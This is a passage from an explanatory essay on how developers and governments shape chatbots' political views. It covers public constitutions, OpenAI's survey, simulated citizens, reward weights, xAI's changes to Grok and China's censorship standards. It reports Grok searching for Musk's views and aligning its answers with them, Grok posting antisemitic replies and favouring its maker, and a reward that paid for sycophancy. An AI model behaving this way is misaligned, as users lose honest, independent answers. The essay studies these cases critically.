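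Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, including one that the AI should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful, and another that it should put marginalised communities first. After they moderated the submissions, 275 statements remained. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity. A constitution can't give a chatbot that ability, but removing the proposal also meant that participants didn't vote on a question about surveillance.

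An algorithm then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. The researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the share of each group that agrees with it:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. A statement with 90% support in group A and 60% in group B would score only 0.54 and fail, even though about 79% of people would have agreed with it. That percentage is based on 708 members in group A and 386 in group B, slightly more in total than the 1,002 reported participants.

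*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The formula is stricter than majority rule because it gives each of the two groups something close to a veto, but it protects smaller minorities much less. If followers of one religion made up 3% of group A, a principle that all of them rejected could still pass easily.

The formula also tends to keep divisive questions about freedom out of the constitution. If group A wanted free speech to come first and group B wanted protection from offensive content, neither principle would pass. The chatbot's answers on the subject would then depend on the rest of its training.

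Anthropic estimated, when it announced the experiment in October 2023, that the public's constitution and the company's shared about half of their ideas. The company's constitution drew partly on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

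Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions. The bias test measures stereotypes about groups, such as older people or members of a religion, so this result is little evidence of the models' political positions. On contentious subjects, the public's model tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer.

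Anthropic also tested both models on OpinionQA, the survey that Santurkar and colleagues built, and reported that the models reflected similar American political ideologies. This isn't surprising, since the models shared a training procedure and many principles, and the voting formula had filtered out the ideas that most divided the two groups. The constitutions may also have affected the models only weakly. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model follows its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) still described the question as uninvestigated.

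### A public survey about OpenAI's rules

OpenAI started from rules it had already written. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All the participants could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer.

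GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Rules on these subjects govern what a chatbot may say, so they affect personal freedom more directly than a general commitment to fairness does.

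The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion, because some of the agreement may come from the ranking model's training. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how the model read the Spec.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the rankings into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they improved the match with participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as a preference for answers that pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

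OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring some and setting others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some proposals only clarified what the Spec already intended, while others would have changed its principles. OpenAI was less willing to alter rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

The reviewers also weighed risks that participants had no reason to consider, such as whether permissive rules would allow large-scale political persuasion aimed at particular groups. Similarly, people who ranked answers involving erotica did not have to think about children's safety or emotional dependence. These explanations suggest that participants often wanted more permissive rules than the company did, which would make this a case where the public favoured more freedom than an elite. But participants ranked answers by their own preferences, and someone who wants a frank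 answer for themselves might still vote to restrict what others can read.

OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, so the public's influence depended on how staff interpreted the rankings. This is closer to elite alignment with public consultation than to majority alignment. OpenAI also changed a document without comparing models trained on the old and new versions, so the effect of the changes on political answers is unknown.

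### Preferences from simulated citizens

Some researchers have simulated the public instead of recruiting it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) first measured models' preferences among 150 US policy proposals, including abolishing the federal death penalty. They had each model choose between two outcomes at a time, presenting each pair in both orders to cancel any tendency to pick the first option.

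From these choices they estimated a "utility" for each policy, a number that represents how strongly the model's choices favour it. The method resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but each utility varies around an average μ with variance σ²:

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ uses the normal curve to convert the gap into a probability. If abolishing the death penalty has an average utility 1 point higher than keeping it, and each option has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses abolition 84% of the time. Larger variances bring the figure closer to 50%.

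Mazeika and colleagues also had a language model play more than 30 politicians and party averages, and measured its preferences in each role in the same way. They used principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements in a few dimensions, to put the politicians and the models on one map. The map's main dimension separated left from right, and most of the models sat close together, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier findings of a left-leaning bias. However, the axes have no fixed meaning, so the map is better for showing which models resemble each other than for showing how far they are from the average voter. It also relies on a model's guesses about the politicians' positions.

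The same method can reveal preferences that might contradict a model's answers to direct questions. From GPT-4o's choices between outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues estimated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The estimate depends on the forced-choice format, which Röttger and colleagues found unreliable for political questions, although Mazeika's team checked that their estimates held up under some changes in presentation.

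To change a model's preferences, Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, a body of randomly selected people who consider a public question. They drew profiles of citizens from US census data and used language models to simulate the citizens' preferences. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to reproduce the assembly's split on each question. On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The map also shows a drop in the model's political bias, though they give no figure for it.

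The model learned to match the assembly's split, so this training should not magnify a modest majority, as preference optimisation with a small β can. But the match applies to forced choices. On open questions, the fine-tuned model named its own highest-utility option only 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before fine-tuning, so ordinary users might notice much less of the change.

No actual citizens took part in the assembly. The census can supply a person's age and income, but a language model supplied the opinions, so any bias in how that model simulates a retired farmer or a young nurse became part of the target. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target, but testing whether this target resembled American opinion would require a comparison with real people.

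### What voters want and what is good for them

An assembly's preferences may still conflict with its members' interests. The politician Edmund Burke argued to voters in Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes people his judgment and betrays them if he gives it up to follow their opinion. Political theorists call such a representative a trustee, as opposed to a delegate, who does what voters ask.

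In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models vote both as delegates and as trustees. They changed only the prompts, so the experiment compares two possible training objectives but doesn't show what training on either would do.

GPT-4o wrote biographies for 100 fictional American voters. As a delegate, each model predicted how the person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes vote and a no vote would serve that person in the short term and the long term. The researchers combined the two estimates in a weighted sum:

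U = w × (short-term score) + (1 − w) × (long-term score)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the model votes for whichever option has the higher U. Suppose it scores universal healthcare at 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term for a small-business owner, and rejecting it at 60 and 50. With w = 0.8, yes scores 48 and no scores 58, so the model votes no. With w = 0.2, yes scores 72 and no scores 52, so it votes yes. The vote changes at w = 0.6, although the voter's opinions and circumstances stay the same.

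The researchers' second method divided the next 30 years into six periods and discounted later ones at an adjustable rate. Their main results average the two methods.

On five subjects where experts largely agree (carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination), the models were generally closer to the experts when they voted as trustees, for long-term interests, than when they voted as delegates. Across the four models, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% as delegates to nearly 100% as trustees.

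On contested subjects such as immigration and healthcare, the trustees moved towards the model's default vote, the position it took when asked for its own view with no voter in mind. These defaults tended to be liberal. The table shows how often votes on contested subjects matched the default.

| | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
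| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The gap between Republican and Democratic profiles shrank from 73 points to 24, mostly because the votes cast on behalf of Republicans changed. On immigration, support for admitting more people rose from 59% to 92%. Such a trustee would cast liberal votes on behalf of many people it predicts would vote the other way.

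Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off between expert knowledge and bias. But every model's default already matched the experts on the five settled subjects, so a drift towards the default could produce both results. A better test would include subjects where a model's default contradicts the experts.

The drift also had exceptions. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet matched its default less often as a trustee (28%) than as a delegate (36%). On tariffs, GPT-4o mini's agreement with its default fell from 64% to 3%. The researchers suspect that this smaller model can't estimate long-term interests reliably.

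The results don't show a consistent move towards or away from personal freedom, as a trustee can be paternalistic on one private matter and stay close to the voter's own view on another. Averaged across the four models, agreement with the default rose from 65% to 96% on whether people should eat less meat, but only from 57% to 64% on whether to regulate abortion more strictly.

Nobody can check these votes against the voters' real interests, because the voters don't exist. The 19% figure for Republicans may partly reflect a stereotype of how Republicans vote. Fulay and colleagues add that widespread use of trustees would give model providers considerable power over other people's decisions. They think users should at least know when a system is acting as a trustee.

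### Different raters and different ways of counting them

Raters' politics can affect what a model learns, even about qualities that don't seem political. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the answers about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and men rated them 18% less toxic than women did.

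The researchers then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Ali and colleagues did not measure political positions, so conservative raters might make a model less emotionally aware without making it more conservative.

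People within each group also disagreed a lot. On a reliability scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, liberals' judgments of toxicity scored 0.39 and conservatives' scored 0.33. Training a model on the "conservative values" of such a group therefore means training it on varied opinions.

How the researchers combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. The table compares how much each method reduced toxicity relative to a model without the extra training.

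| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use the first rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Unanimous ratings may have done poorly because there were too few of them, since raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. A shortage of data explains the majority-vote result less well, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting probably did worse because it discards how strongly the minority disagrees. If two people find an answer harmless and a third finds it very toxic, the third rating changes the average but not the majority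 vote.

### Changing the weights directly

A developer can also change a model's politics without consulting anyone. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, to divide the company's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. They used 89 of these in their experiments, mainly the ones on which answers differed enough to matter. A language model scored each answer on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum:

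R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

Each s is the score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. The researchers had the model they were about to train rank answers using the constitution as a guide, then set the initial weights to those that best predicted its rankings.

Two of the criteria measured how fully an answer developed liberal and conservative arguments. An earlier draft used a single criterion for political balance, which could not distinguish an answer that argued both sides from one that argued neither. The researchers kept the weights on the other 87 criteria the same while raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, and they also did the reverse.

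They measured each adjustment against σ, the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidate answers. An adjustment of size k raises one weight by kσ/2 and lowers the other by the same amount. Suppose two answers are equal except that one scores a point higher on conservative argument and a point lower on liberal argument. Raising the conservative weight and lowering the liberal one increases that answer's reward by kσ relative to the other's. At k = 1, this is a full standard deviation, which could easily outweigh a moderate difference in clarity or accuracy.

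For each prompt, the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set and fine-tuned the model on those answers, regardless of how far each was ahead of the alternatives. They did this with three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) and tested them on 2,000 questions about 25 American political topics. Another language model rated whether liberals or conservatives would like each answer more, from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative).

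All three models moved in the intended direction, including on topics left out of the fine-tuning. The researchers also put the same questions to existing models from other developers. Changing two of the 89 weights was enough for Gemma and Qwen to reach or exceed both ends of the political range those models covered.

By comparison, harmfulness stayed fairly stable, as did general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, though some fine-tuned models scored below their starting point. However, when the researchers increased the reward for helpfulness, some models became more liberal, especially Gemma when its weights strongly favoured conservative arguments. Gaebler and colleagues caution that training that optimises the reward continuously, instead of selecting from a fixed set of answers, might have unintended effects.

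The scale measures partisan appeal rather than support for personal freedom. The researchers did not test a criterion for freedom, though the same method would probably work for one.

The experiment also showed that the effective weights can depart from a written constitution. Anthropic's constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Gemma used that constitution as a guide when making its rankings, yet the weights estimated from them gave sycophancy a positive reward. The researchers could see and correct the mistake because the weight was explicit, whereas it would have been hidden in an ordinary reward model.

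Public participation in writing a constitution leaves the same gap, because agreeing on the principles doesn't settle how much each one counts. Huang and colleagues considered weighting the principles by participants' votes, so that training would draw more often on those with the widest support. They decided against it to keep the public's constitution comparable with Anthropic's, so the votes determined only which principles were included.

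## Grok and the views of its owner

In an experiment, Gaebler and colleagues shifted a model's politics by changing two weights. Elon Musk has tried, often in public, to shift the politics of Grok, a commercial chatbot made by his company xAI. xAI was founded in 2023 and is now part of SpaceX. People use Grok in an app or tag it in posts on X, Musk's social network.

Musk says he wants a "maximum truth-seeking" AI, and xAI says it aims for political neutrality. Musk also considers rival chatbots "woke" and often complains that Grok is too. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, the AI accountability researcher Aaron Snoswell points out that these statements make Musk's influence easier to trace than that of other companies' leaders.

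### Complaints and changes in 2025

In February 2025, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to disregard sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) cites xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, as confirming the change. In May, an employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled the new instruction.

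Musk himself usually complained about single answers. In June, a user on X objected when Grok said that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. When another user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his favourite subjects, as WUSF (2025) reports.

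Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It also added an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. In an earlier prompt, xAI had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

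### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025, The New York Times published a test of these changes. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, which lets developers use the model in their own software. They put xAI's old system prompts before the questions, one version at a time, and compared the answers.

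By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. The Times adds, in a passage quoted by FlowingData, that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Of the 41 answers, then, at least 21 moved right and about 14 moved left, so the difference may be as small as seven.

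One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics", but with the 6 July prompt it answered that data and analysis linked the left to more violent incidents.

Because this design keeps the model and the questions the same, a consistent difference between two sets of answers must come from the system prompt. The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a business version that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the prompt probably caused much of the slant in the public version.

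The design cannot detect changes in training. If xAI retrained Grok between May and July, replaying the May prompt shows how the later model responds to it, not what users read in May. The method also leaves out the posts that Grok reads when someone tags it on X, and any instructions that xAI did not publish. "Unprompted Grok", the comparison without a prompt, may also have had hidden instructions in 2025. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that when researchers used a newer Grok through the API in 2026, every request carried about 1,240 tokens that they could neither see nor remove.

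The leftward shift in a third of the answers suggests that a prompt gives an owner only rough control. An instruction to be "politically incorrect" doesn't specify a position on abortion, so the model may have relied on what it learned in training. Gaebler and colleagues got more consistent results from fine-tuning, even on topics the training examples didn't cover.

### The failure of 8 July

On 8 July, Grok posted praise of Hitler and antisemitic remarks on X, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused its replies that evening and later apologised. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's explanation that an update to the code around Grok, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours.

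xAI's engineers tested the instructions to find the ones responsible, and blamed three. The first told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct. The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, the company said, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler, so if xAI's diagnosis is right, the side effect was far worse than anything in the text of the prompt.

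That diagnosis doesn't explain an exchange from the preceding weekend, before the code change, which MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes. A user asked Grok whether a particular group was responsible for subversive themes in Hollywood films, and it answered "Yes, Jewish executives". An earlier version of Grok had criticised "antisemitic myths" on the same subject. The new public prompt is a more likely cause of the newer reply than the old instructions, but chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single reply is weak evidence.

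The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the "tell it like it is" line did not appear in the history of system prompts that xAI had published. Outsiders who relied on that history, including anyone replaying old prompts, would have missed an instruction that xAI blamed for the failure.

xAI removed the old code and temporarily withdrew the permission for politically incorrect claims. The first update after the failure moved Grok's answers well to the left, but xAI reversed this within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections*. On 8 July, Grok's answer was that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, after xAI had told it not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two. On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

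### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt by asking, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." The model searched X for Musk's posts on Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas. Users saw similar searches on abortion and immigration, but not when they asked for the best type of mango.

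No published instruction directed Grok to search for Musk's views. For controversial questions, the prompt called for sources representing all sides. xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), is that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI. It therefore searched for what the company or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that.

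*xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that when users asked "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", Grok consulted a range of sources and sometimes drew up a table of arguments for each side. This difference suggests that Musk's opinions influenced Grok's answers through how it interpreted whose view it was supposed to give, and that no one had to instruct it to use them.

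xAI first added a note to the prompt that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was preparing a fix to the model itself. On 15 July, it told Grok that answers must come from its "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Users could read the new line within hours, but they had no way to check whether xAI had also retrained the model.

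### What xAI told its raters

A system prompt takes effect almost immediately, and outsiders can study it if the company publishes it. Training takes longer, and outsiders can read only what employees disclose about it. The best evidence about Grok's training comes from Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a February 2025 investigation based on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees.

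xAI called its raters "tutors" and gave them ten principles for judging answers. Two concern freedom directly: "Allow personal freedom as a guiding principle" and "Uphold freedom of speech". Others told tutors to be unbiased, to avoid moralising and to minimise equivocation. Personal freedom was therefore an explicit part of Grok's training objective, but the principles do not show how much it counted when it conflicted with something else.

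In one of the worked examples, Grok was asked whether people can be racist against white people. It answered yes, then added that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. xAI marked this as a violation because the "however" undermined what should have been "a hard yes". An answer about the border crisis failed because it listed government measures without mentioning the government's critics. Tutors also had to penalise answers claiming that both sides had merit "when, in fact, they do not", so the people who wrote the instructions decided which disputes had two sides.

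Tutors received a warning about "woke ideology" and a list of subjects, including racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them. A separate "political neutrality" project taught Grok to be more open to ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. Four workers thought Grok's training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one thought xAI's tutor training seemed designed to filter out people with left-leaning views. Another worker, who had done similar work elsewhere, considered the job quite normal.

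Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, gave a different reason for a rightward lean, telling Wired that models should perhaps lean slightly towards Trump "because he won the popular vote". This is an argument for majority alignment, although Trump received just under half of the vote in 2024. The rating instructions look more like elite alignment, since the company wrote them to suit its owner's idea of bias.

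Nobody outside xAI knows how much these instructions changed Grok. The company laid off at least 500 of its 1,500 raters, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, but kept hiring specialists in fields such as medicine and finance. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that Musk has asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, but Snoswell notes that outsiders don't know whether xAI used the replies.

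### Changes in 2026

In February 2026, Musk promoted a new version, Grok 4.20, with screenshots of one-word answers. Newsmax's *Musk* (2026) reports that Grok answered "No" when asked whether the United States stood on stolen land, while its rivals gave longer or more qualified replies. It also answered "yes" when asked whether "White Pride" was acceptable. Musk chose the examples, so they are better evidence of what he wanted from Grok than of how it usually behaves. They match the old rating instructions, which rewarded an unqualified yes over a qualified one.

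Timoneda ran the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in early February and Grok 4.3 in July. The newer model took a position on abortion more readily, and gave one to 34% of strongly liberal users at the first test question. It also responded to conservatives more often than Grok 3 did. In the July tests, Grok was the only system whose answers on gun control matched the user's apparent politics on abortion. Timoneda finds that the change between the two releases fits Musk's public statements, but cannot tell whether xAI intended it. Nobody can repeat the comparison, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

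*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested Grok 4.1 and seven other models in 20 role-play scenarios. In one, the model's character learns that the police have installed AI cameras. A privacy group then asks the character to sue, crime falls, and finally the system wrongly flags the character as a suspect. Three language models scored the answers on ten traits, such as attachment to tradition, and the researchers combined these scores into a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

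Grok averaged −7.81, while the other models averaged between 25 and 39. But Grok's scores varied widely between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 30.83. For 20 scenarios, the standard error is

30.83 / √20 ≈ 6.9

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −22 to +7. Grok's average is therefore statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.27). The paper also gives scores of −22.7 and −17.84 for Grok without reconciling them.

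As a check, Khetan and Khetan gave the three judges, one of which was Grok, a deliberately balanced answer, and they scored it at +15.5 on average rather than zero. Measured from that score, Grok was about 23 points to the right and Meta's Llama, the most left-leaning model, was about 23 points to the left.

Part of the gap between Grok and the other models comes from how it expresses its views. On this scale, moral certainty counts as conservative and "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal. Based on the trait averages, these two traits account for about a quarter of the gap between Grok and the average model. A company that trains a chatbot not to equivocate will move it to the right on this scale even if its opinions stay the same.

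The results on personal freedom were mixed. Grok rejected the police cameras and scored slightly below average on deference to authority. Like the other seven models, it supported letting people with extreme views give a talk. But it scored lowest on openness to different identities and ways of life, at 7.4 out of 20 compared with an average of 13.3. Role-play answers may also reflect the character being played more than how the model usually answers.

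Web search can itself introduce a political lean. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The researchers used the API because the ordinary apps declined to recommend anyone when asked directly.

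Parikh then turned off web search for a sample of 30 races. GPT still chose Democrats in 24, while Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. With search on, Grok had cited X in 41% of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. Parikh concludes that Grok's lean came from its search terms and sources, while GPT's was already in its weights. Training or the hidden tokens might still have influenced what Grok searched for. Stanford APARC reports that adding X search strengthened left-leaning voting recommendations in Japan, so X does not push every model to the right.

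Grok also shows some favouritism towards xAI itself. *Corporate Loyalty* tested whether models respond more favourably to news stories about their own maker than to stories about other companies. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no partiality) to 1 (complete partiality).

### Whether xAI is correcting an inherited bias

Musk's defence is that chatbots lean left because the internet they learn from does. In July 2025, he wrote that the internet holds far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense because "The right doesn’t write very much!" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). Hobart later made a similar argument, and the training data that Ceron and colleagues sampled did lean left. The Times's result for "Unprompted Grok" also fits, because the underlying model still resembled its rivals even after xAI's raters had worked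 against "woke" answers.

Grok has also done well in some independent tests. Vetto, a little-known benchmark publisher, ran long conversations in 54 scenarios and found that Grok 4.3 met Vetto's standard of neutrality 72% of the time, compared with 57% for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8. In a Washington Post test, 40% of Grok's answers leaned left and 33% leaned right, a more even split than ChatGPT's, according to The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026).

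But an imbalance in the training text does not show which answers are wrong. When Grok's answer about the greatest threat to civilisation changed from misinformation to low fertility, one debatable opinion replaced another, and Musk holds the new one. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that the scientist Andrew Dessler found Grok 3 repeating well-worn arguments for climate denial that earlier versions had not promoted. Giving such arguments more room makes a chatbot less accurate, even if it moves the chatbot's average position closer to the political centre.

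The way Musk corrected Grok was also flawed. He reacted to answers that he or his followers disliked, and most of these leaned left. People rarely complained about errors in the other direction, so those were less likely to be corrected. A fixed set of politically opposed questions, chosen before anyone had seen Grok's answers, would catch mistakes on both sides.

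## Chinese models and the state's rules for their answers

Chinese companies have to test a public chatbot on large sets of questions before release to check whether its answers comply with the state's rules. Some of these rules are political, so they affect what companies train their models to say and to refuse.

### From a legal duty to a test score

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values", an official list that includes freedom, democracy and patriotism. It also forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image.

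Article 17 requires a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise society to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed this process in 2024. The regulator also audits models, paying particular attention to politically sensitive questions.

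The final rules were milder than the April 2023 draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, which required all generated content to "reflect the Socialist Core Values". The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports that the government dropped a threatened fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), limited the security review to public services, and asked companies to take effective measures instead of guaranteeing results. Companies that break the rules still face penalties under other laws.

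A phrase such as "harming the nation's image" is too vague for an engineer to know which answers to reward. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), written by China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, turned the legal duty into tests whose results providers submit when they register. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which have to pass its tests, helped to draft it.

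Both versions list 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, a category that covers subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 concern commercial misconduct, individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Providers write their own test questions but must include a minimum number for each risk. Both versions set the same pass marks.

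| What the provider tests | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

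The 90% test applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't pass it just by filtering out bad answers afterwards and has to change the model. The 2025 standard also makes the legal duty part of the training objective, because it requires companies to treat safety as a main measure of quality during training. It suggests using the test questions to improve the model and fine-tuning on examples that annotators have labelled for safety.

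The 2024 version also included instructions for providers to guide models towards "positive" content and to keep state-blocked information out of the training data. The main requirements of the 2025 version contain neither instruction, but the political risks remain.

### One question on its way to a user

A user might ask what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when the army crushed a protest movement. The standard doesn't mention this question, so the company has to classify it, and would probably choose to refuse it. Its engineers could then add refusals to the fine-tuning examples, or tell raters to prefer a refusal to an answer.

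The preference needn't be very strong. If the starting model refuses the question 1% of the time, reaching 95% requires a shift in log-odds of

ln(0.95 / 0.05) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 7.54

With β = 0.1, this requires a reward gap of 0.754, which raters would produce by choosing the refusal 68% of the time. Real settings may differ, but a company that wants to pass the refusal test comfortably can do so easily.

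Companies have a different incentive with the question "Is China an autocracy?" The standard requires the bank of questions that a model should answer to include some about China's political system. If a company includes this one, a refusal counts against the 5% limit, while a critical answer may count as harming the national image. The easiest way to pass both tests is to train the model to give the official answer, although the standard does not prescribe an answer.

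The public app has further controls. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor questions and replies, and interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. The standard calls for keyword lists of at least 10,000 terms, which companies should update weekly. It also requires measures such as suspending service to users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw a chatbot service delete whole conversations.

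DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its R1 model, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run R1 without the app's filters. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to eight systems, including R1 on DeepSeek's own service and R1 on Amazon's servers, and measured how far each system's answers differed from the others'. The answers from DeepSeek's service clearly stood out, while those from Amazon's servers did not. On American political issues, the two versions of R1 gave very similar answers.

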